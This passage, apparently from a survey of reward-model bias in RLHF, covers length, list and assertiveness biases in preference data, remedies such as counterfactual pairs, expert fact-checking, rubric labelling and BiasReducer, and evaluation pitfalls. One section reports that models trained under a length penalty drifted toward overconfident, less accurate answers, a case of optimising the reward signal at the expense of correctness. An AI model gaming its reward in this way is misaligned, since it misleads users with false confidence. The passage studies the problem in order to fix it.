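The design of the new pairs makes this likely. The answer with the feature always loses, so a reward model can get every new label right by penalizing lists, without comparing the answers' content. In effect, the remedy adds an opposite artifact, much as deleting only the easy entailments would in an inference dataset. The labeling rule is also doubtful for lists, because people usually preferred the structured version in the test pairs. Some of the losing answers may therefore have become better than the winners after GPT-4o rewrote them.

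A less one-sided set would also include pairs in which the better answer has the feature and is preferred. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* comes closer to this by building some pairs with similar content but different lengths, and others with similar lengths but different content. The second kind trains the model to distinguish answers by content without training it to penalise length. The paper reports less length bias and more concise answers from the language model trained afterwards.

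### Experts, fact-checkers and written criteria

Rules work best for features that a developer is confident should never matter. When an annotator has preferred an answer that confidently states the wrong dose, correcting that choice takes someone who knows the right dose. An expert or fact-checker can judge whether the answer is true regardless of how it sounds.

When Hosking and colleagues checked assertive answers themselves, they caught many errors that their crowdworkers had missed. But they were looking for errors, not choosing the answer they preferred, so this isn't evidence that expertise makes people's preferences less sensitive to tone. Shinoda and colleagues expect skilled annotators to prefer a short answer that correctly explains the loss of chlorophyll to a long one, full of bold text, that claims trees release an "autumn hormone". That is plausible, but they offer it as an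 illustration, not a finding.

To test this, researchers could give trained and untrained raters the same counterfactual pairs and compare how often each group chooses the assertive or padded version. Until then, it is safer to ask experts only about facts. They can mark which answers contain errors, and the developer can overrule a preference label when only one answer in the pair is wrong. This would correct a label that favors an answer with the wrong dose, while raters would still decide whether a paragraph or a list is better.

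Labelling answers against written criteria may reduce some format biases. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback by scoring each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won. *From Lists to Emojis* describes the format biases in this dataset as less pronounced than in others and suggests that the criteria may be the reason. The figures show weaker biases for length and bold text, but not for lists. In UltraFeedback, 34.5% of winning answers and 27.9% of losing ones contained a list. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people chose without any criteria, the figures were 38.8% and 31.7%, which is almost the same gap. The datasets also contain different answers, so the criteria may not be the reason for the weaker length and bold-text biases either.

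The people who write the criteria set the standard, and they also decide how to combine the scores. In a simple average of four scores, truthfulness counts for a quarter, so an answer that loses two points for a false statement can make them up by seeming more helpful.

Evidence from human raters is less encouraging. Wu and Aji found that scoring aspects separately did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people either scored answers against a rubric or chose between them, and the researchers had constructed the answers to differ in quality. People who chose between answers picked the better one 66.9% of the time. Choosing worked better than rubric scoring, even though a comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric took 4.7.

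About two thirds of that lead over chance was associated with length. The paper cautions that this isn't necessarily bias, because the better answers in its data also tended to be longer. The same ambiguity therefore affects both preference datasets and a test meant to find the best way of collecting them.

### Votes for the plainer answer

One way to test a remedy is to look at choices that go against the usual taste. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a "style-conflict" test from Arena votes, apparently by selecting cases in which people preferred the less stylish answer. Five reward models agreed with those votes 32.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing, so most of the models systematically scored the rejected answer higher.

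Further training with RRM's method raised the average to 37.6%. This fits the concern that a preference among on-topic answers can persist when off-topic ones are added, though RRM's own model was trained with the method from the start rather than adapted from a finished model.

The team's own method, BiasReducer, changes only a reward model's last layer, which converts the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. The developer lists features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each feature, the method finds the direction in the representation that varies with it and reduces that direction's weight in the score. For a new dataset, the method selects the features that most affect the scores, without using data on which answers people preferred. Correcting several features at once raised the average agreement to 50.8%.

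A test made up only of such votes can also reward overcorrection. Suppose people choose the more stylish of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The best predictor of their votes would pick the stylish answer every time and score zero on the cases where they chose the plain one. A reward model that always picked the plain answer would score 100%. BiasReducer's RM-Bench results are for the hard split, which has the same weakness, as the length corrections tested by Shinoda and colleagues show. BiasReducer partly guards against overcorrection by limiting how much a correction can lower accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs. But other models labeled most Skywork pairs, so accuracy on them is only a loose measure of what people prefer.

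### When correcting one feature changes another

Even a correction that works on the feature it targets can make a language model worse in some other way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens in y) / 100

With λ at 4, an answer loses four points for every 100 tokens. The researchers compared penalties of 0, 4 and 8, training four models with each. The penalty shortened the answers, but the models also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes, not the reward model alone.

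Lamparth and colleagues explain this as pressure moving from one feature to another. Training still pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, and once length is penalized too heavily, the easiest remaining way to raise the score may be to sound certain. A simpler reason could also be that qualifications take up words, so a model that has to be brief may drop "probably" and "as far as is known" first. In either case, a developer who measured only length would have counted the correction as a success.

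The researchers also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out. Suppose a developer estimates how strongly the scores depend on length in a test set and subtracts exactly that amount. By construction, the corrected scores no longer depend on length in that set. But the language model then writes answers unlike those in the test set, and for these the corrected scores may again depend on length, or lead the model towards more confident answers than before. A real improvement, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection that makes answers worse can all produce the same results on the fixed set, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

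Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with the evidence needed to confirm that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. They recommend using a corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

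These measurements also need care because features of text overlap. Shorter answers usually contain fewer headings and lists, so a length correction can appear to have removed a model's preference for formatting when it has only shortened the answers. When Ferrara and colleagues tested BA-DPO on formatting, they therefore adjusted the formatting rate for answer length before comparing models.
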